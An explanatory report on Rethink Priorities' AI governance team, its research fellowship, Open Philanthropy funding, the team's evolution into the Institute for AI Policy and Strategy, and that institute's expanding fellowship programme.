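Rethink Priorities said much of its commissioned work in 2022 was never published, particularly in AI governance and global health. Some of the longtermist research carried information hazards, meaning publishing it might help someone do harm. Other pieces were quick answers to a specific question, and rewriting them for the public would have taken more time than it was worth. The organization did not say which of these projects involved fellows.

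This makes the fellows' published work an unreliable sample. Cottier's study may be unusually good, or it may just have been on a subject that RP could discuss openly. A short private memo could also have mattered more than a long public report if it changed a large grant. That was realistic at RP, where projects that year were most often meant to have an effect by influencing Open Philanthropy. But strangers can't correct a private memo, and Cottier's experience suggests that such corrections can matter a lot.

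Zhang thought that the general longtermism team's private work was not unusually valuable or very time-consuming compared with its public work. If the same were true of the AIGS team, its public projects would be a fair guide to the rest, but RP described a larger share of that team's work as unpublished. Without a count of the AI governance fellows, a typical fellow's output can't be calculated either. No later cohort added to the evidence. Peter Wildeford confirmed in the May 2023 discussion of *AI strategy career pipeline* that RP was not running a fellowship that year because it lacked capacity and money.

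## How fellows fed the AI governance team and the institute that followed

Rethink Priorities (RP) says that its AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team began in about the last quarter of 2021 and that "key stakeholders" in effective altruism had asked for it. The team's first fellowship began in January 2022. By late 2022 the team had 12 people, including fellows, contractors and a research assistant.

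RP did not say how many of the 12 were temporary, but probably about half were. The longtermism department had three people at the start of 2022, at least one of them on the general longtermism team, so the AI team had at most two. During the year RP hired four permanent staff for the AI team: Ashwin Acharya, Shaun Ee, Amanda El-Dakhakhni and Erich Grunewald. The other six were presumably fellows and contractors, plus anyone who joined after RP drew up its list of new staff.

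That list does not describe any of the four as a former fellow, although it describes a new colleague in animal welfare as one. Ee had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government, El-Dakhakhni had worked in the US Senate and the White House, and Grunewald had been a programmer at a hedge fund. Fellows enlarged the team in its first year, but its first permanent hires seem to have come from elsewhere.

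### Who paid for the team

Open Philanthropy provided most of the known funding. In July 2021 it recommended a contract with RP for research on AI governance, partly because the results might inform its own grants in AI policy. The contract was worth $612,185, a figure Open Philanthropy updated in March 2022. Open Philanthropy then recommended $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research.

Two more grants came after the team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs, "including researcher development". It added $828,049 that spring for the same purposes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support April 2024* (2024). The four awards total about $7.1 million. Open Philanthropy gave no separate figure for fellows, so the fellowship's cost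 can't be calculated from these awards.

Rethink Priorities (2023) expected to spend about $11.4 million that year, including roughly $2.6 million (23%) on AI. The two-year grant, spread evenly, would have paid for about half of the AI budget.

RP had set up its general longtermism team largely to work with the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund ceased to exist when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the team had to look for other funders and reconsider its research. The AIGS team was better placed because it still had Open Philanthropy as a funder.

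RP planned to finish building an AI governance team of "permanent researchers and rotating fellows" in 2023. With stays of three to five months, one fellowship position could take two to four people a year, and RP could get to know each fellow before deciding whether to offer a permanent job. Rotation would also have given staff regular practice at managing. RP estimated about a 35% chance that a shortage of management capacity would hold back its most ambitious growth plan, and one remedy it proposed was to have potential managers supervise fellows.

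But the rotation stopped almost as soon as RP announced it, because RP lacked the capacity and money for a fellowship in 2023.

### Where the fellows went

Only a few of the AI governance fellows can be traced. Cottier went to Epoch AI, which the AIGS team had advised when it was starting out. RP was also Epoch's fiscal sponsor and had supported its first hiring round. Cottier now leads Epoch's work on AI data centres, which is close to the subject of his fellowship. In November 2026 he estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee.

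Abi Olvera was not a typical early-career entrant. According to IAPS's *Abi Olvera*, she had spent more than seven years as a diplomat at the US State Department. She kept her link with the team after it became IAPS, as an affiliate. Her present job is at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, as MATS's *Abi Olvera* records. (MATS is a training programme for AI safety researchers, and she sits on its board.)

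Joe O'Brien is the best-documented case of a fellow who joined the permanent team. His IAPS biography, *Joe O'Brien*, lists fellowships at RP and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that also trains newcomers to the field. By June 2023 he was a Research Assistant on the AIGS team, and he later became a Researcher at IAPS. The biography doesn't name the RP team that hosted him as a fellow, so he may have started on another team, as Max Räuker did.

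| Name | Fellowship at RP | What came next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Cottier | Research Fellow, AIGS | Staff researcher, then senior researcher, at Epoch AI | Cottier |
| Abi Olvera | Policy Fellow, AIGS | Contractor and affiliate; later Research Director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI | IAPS; MATS |
| Joe O'Brien | Fellow, team not stated | Research Assistant at RP, then Researcher at IAPS | IAPS |
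| Max Räuker | Research Fellow, general longtermism | AI governance survey at RP; later LawAI | Zhang; LawAI |
| Hannah McKay | Research Fellow, animal welfare | Research Assistant at RP | Rethink Priorities |

Like O'Brien, McKay joined RP's staff after her fellowship, but on the wild animal welfare team. She had spent the fellowship studying how AI might monitor the welfare of wild animals, particularly through the sounds they make.

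The table leaves out other junior members of the AIGS team because their biographies don't indicate that they started as fellows. IAPS's *Oliver Guest* and *Onni Aarne* don't mention an RP fellowship, and neither does Bill Anderson-Samways's entry in the Social Market Foundation's *Our People*. Patrick Levermore, a Research Assistant in 2023, has no documented fellowship either.

Of these, Aarne is the least certain to have been a fellow. He has worked since 2022, partly at RP, on compute policy, the governance of the chips and data centres that AI needs. He is not on RP's list of permanent staff hired in 2022, which could equally mean that he was a fellow, was on a contract or started later. A short biography can also leave out a three-month post, particularly if the person later took a longer job at the same place.

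### Fewer subjects and shorter projects

In late 2022 the AIGS team had 12 people and listed a dozen ongoing activities, though RP said the list was incomplete. Besides the projects on diffusion, intermediate goals and US policy proposals, the team was looking into agreements between the US and China, ways to monitor who owns AI chips, and rewards for people who find safety problems in AI systems. It was also mentoring promising people outside RP and planning a second retreat on AI strategy. About 35 researchers and practitioners had attended the first one that September.

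By June 2023 the team had 11 staff and had cut its main subjects to four, which it called workstreams. Most of these workstreams were less than three months old.

The compute workstream studied American limits on chip exports. Grunewald was estimating how many restricted chips China could make or smuggle in, while Aarne investigated features built into a chip that could block dangerous uses or let a developer prove what it had done with the hardware. Guest, the only member of the China workstream, was studying unofficial diplomacy on AI risk, among other topics.

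Three people, including O'Brien, worked on recommendations for the leading AI companies. They planned to publish a new set every two to four weeks, starting in mid-August. Each measure would have an easy version that a company could adopt immediately and more demanding versions for when the risks grew. The fourth workstream, on US regulation, would spend its first three months helping contacts in think tanks and government who already had the standing to influence policy.

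The team also wanted to publish faster. It planned to split large projects into several small ones and normally have each person do one major thing at a time. Michael Aird, who by then co-led the team, gave two main reasons. Governments and the public had become more concerned about AI than the team had expected, which created opportunities to influence policy, but those opportunities might not last. Events were also moving quickly, so long strategic studies went out of date sooner. He thought shorter projects would have been a good idea anyway.

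For the same reasons, the team would also pay somewhat more attention to governments and domestic law, and somewhat less to AI companies and broad strategic questions. It would do more to promote its proposals and make itself known outside its existing network, though it would still spend more time working out which proposals were best. Most of these shifts were small or moderate, and Aird said some might later reverse.

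The team's two best-known publications from its first year were soon partly out of date, which supports the change to faster work. But a team that expects results in a few weeks has less time for something as detailed as the diffusion study.

The team had no fellowship when it made the change, although short projects ought to suit fellows, who have only a few months. A fellow could finish one, see whether anybody used it, and start another.

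Lack of money was probably the main obstacle. In June the AIGS team said that it had enough managers and operations support to hire if it got more funding, and that decision-makers wanted more work than its staff could supply. It hoped to start hiring for several workstreams that autumn, but it might have spent any new money on permanent researchers, who, unlike fellows, don't need replacing every few months.

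### A new institute inside the old organisation

In autumn 2023 the team began working under a new name. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes a think tank that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI through research and through better "coordination and talent pipelines" in the field. The institute had its own research agendas and would also write quick briefings when decision-makers needed them. Rethink Priorities said the institute had "evolved out of" the AIGS team.

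IAPS launched with three teams, on AI regulation, compute governance, and international governance and China. Work on AI companies no longer had its own team, though the AIGS team had made it one of four priorities only a few months earlier. The launch announcement lists three areas but then refers to "the above four areas", so the institute may have dropped the fourth late in drafting the announcement. O'Brien, who had worked on AI companies, later joined the Policy and Standards team.

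IAPS did not become a separate charity when it changed its name. According to IAPS's *Governance*, RP is its fiscal sponsor and provides its operations, and the institute is accountable to RP's board of directors. In May 2026, *After Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) set out how the US government could respond to the national security risks of frontier AI. IAPS's website still described the institute as a project under RP's fiscal sponsorship at that time, and there is no sign of a change since.

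This makes "spin-off" a slightly misleading word for IAPS, which has its own brand, staff pages and research agenda but legally remains a project of Rethink Priorities. In early 2026, Rethink Priorities set out to rebuild its own AI strategy work by creating a team to analyse how to handle transformative AI and help start new projects. It could have given this work to IAPS.

### Effective altruist money and independence

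IAPS attracted press attention within weeks. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, an article for the news site Semafor, Matsakis (2023) counted it among several well-funded groups that had recently appeared in Washington, most of them linked to effective altruism. She traced its money through RP to Open Philanthropy's $2.7 million grant, and then to Open Philanthropy's main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. A person familiar with the matter told her that IAPS was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank that Open Philanthropy had also funded. Neither organisation answered her requests for comment.

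IAPS was RP's own team under another name, though Matsakis's description of it as a group that RP was funding suggests two separate organisations. Her account of where the money came from agrees with Open Philanthropy's. Her larger criticism was that these groups shared one broad ideology, concerned mainly with AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on the planet, and that lawmakers would also need to hear from people outside it.

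IAPS calls intellectual independence one of its core values. It relies on philanthropic organisations and individual donors, and accepts no money from for-profit organisations or from anyone whose funding it believes might compromise that independence. This policy rules out payments from AI companies, which helps protect the institute's independence when it recommends how those companies should behave.

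The policy does much less about dependence on one philanthropic funder. Rethink Priorities had acknowledged in 2022 that it often relied on a few donors, or on a single one for some projects. It also said that Open Philanthropy would help guide the AI governance team's priorities, along with other stakeholders and RP's own judgement. Matsakis offered no evidence that the funder had dictated a conclusion. The funder probably had no need to, because a funder that helps choose the questions already has considerable influence, and the people involved largely agreed on what mattered.

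### IAPS starts its own fellowship

IAPS soon began recruiting its own fellows. On Think Tanks posted what seems to be its first call, for ten fellows. They would work on a supervisor's agenda, remotely except for two weeks together in person. Their tasks could include assisting with research, condensing policy ideas for government agencies, or co-writing briefs and opinion pieces. IAPS expected people early or midway through their careers, with some work experience, to fit best.

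The programme then grew quickly.

| | RP, 2022 | IAPS, first call | IAPS, summer 2026 | IAPS, spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 13 across all of RP | 10 | 28 | Up to 45 |
| Length | Three to five months | Three months | Three months | Three months, with possible extension |
| Pay for three months | About $15,750 to $16,750 | Amount not given | $15,000, or $22,000 for Senior Fellows | $18,000, or $24,000 for Senior Fellows |
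| Place | Remote | Remote, with two weeks in person | Remote or Washington, with two weeks together there | Remote, Washington or London, with two weeks together in Washington |

If RP's advertised salary was annual, as the table assumes, an ordinary IAPS Fellow in 2026 earned slightly less than an RP fellow had four years earlier, even before adjusting for inflation. The 2027 stipend is higher, and fellows who work from Washington or London get another $3,000.

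The range of entrants became much wider. On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* mentioned past fellows with decades of experience and others halfway through an undergraduate degree. Rutgers University carried an advertisement for the same round addressed to professionals who wanted to "pivot into AI policy".

IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* names ten Senior Fellows and 18 Fellows. The Senior Fellows include Yvette Bourcicot, who had helped run personnel policy for the US Army, and Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO. The Fellows include Randy Chang, a second-year student at the University of North Carolina. Ten of the 18 Fellows were studying for a degree, so the programme still accepted beginners. Several members of the cohort had already completed fellowships elsewhere, as O'Brien had.

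IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers two tracks. Research fellows settle on a research question with their supervisor in the first weeks, then lead the analysis and writing and try to produce something publishable. Applied fellows help with practical policy work. Earlier fellows in that track have run workshops, drafted memos and helped assess grant applications.

The research track is close to what RP offered in 2022, when fellows led or joined research projects. The applied track has no obvious equivalent in RP's advertisement. RP was more flexible about hours. In a 2022 discussion of GovAI's new policy team, a member of the AIGS team said that RP's fellows could work from 20 to 40 hours a week. IAPS expects full-time work and makes exceptions only for outstanding candidates.

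IAPS also splits supervision between a mentor, who meets each fellow weekly, and a fellowship coordinator, who gives separate weekly coaching on careers, project management and productivity. At RP in 2021, a fellow's manager did most of this and was often new to managing. Many of the IAPS mentors work at other organisations, such as RAND and The Future Society, so the institute can take more fellows than its own researchers could supervise. But a fellow with an outside mentor may see little of how IAPS itself does research.

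Both programmes aim to prepare people for further work in the field. RP's also aims to give its own staff practice at managing. IAPS describes its programme as a "talent development program" and does not mention this second aim, which removes one possible conflict between the fellow's interests and the host's.

The people involved are the reason to consider the IAPS fellowship a successor to RP's, though neither organisation calls it one and IAPS doesn't mention the earlier programme when it describes the new one. El-Dakhakhni and Aarne, both from the old AIGS team, were among the mentors IAPS featured from its 2026 cohort. IAPS has also hired from its own programme, as RP hoped to do with its rotating fellows. As a fellow, Dave Banerjee wrote a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, and he is now a researcher at IAPS.
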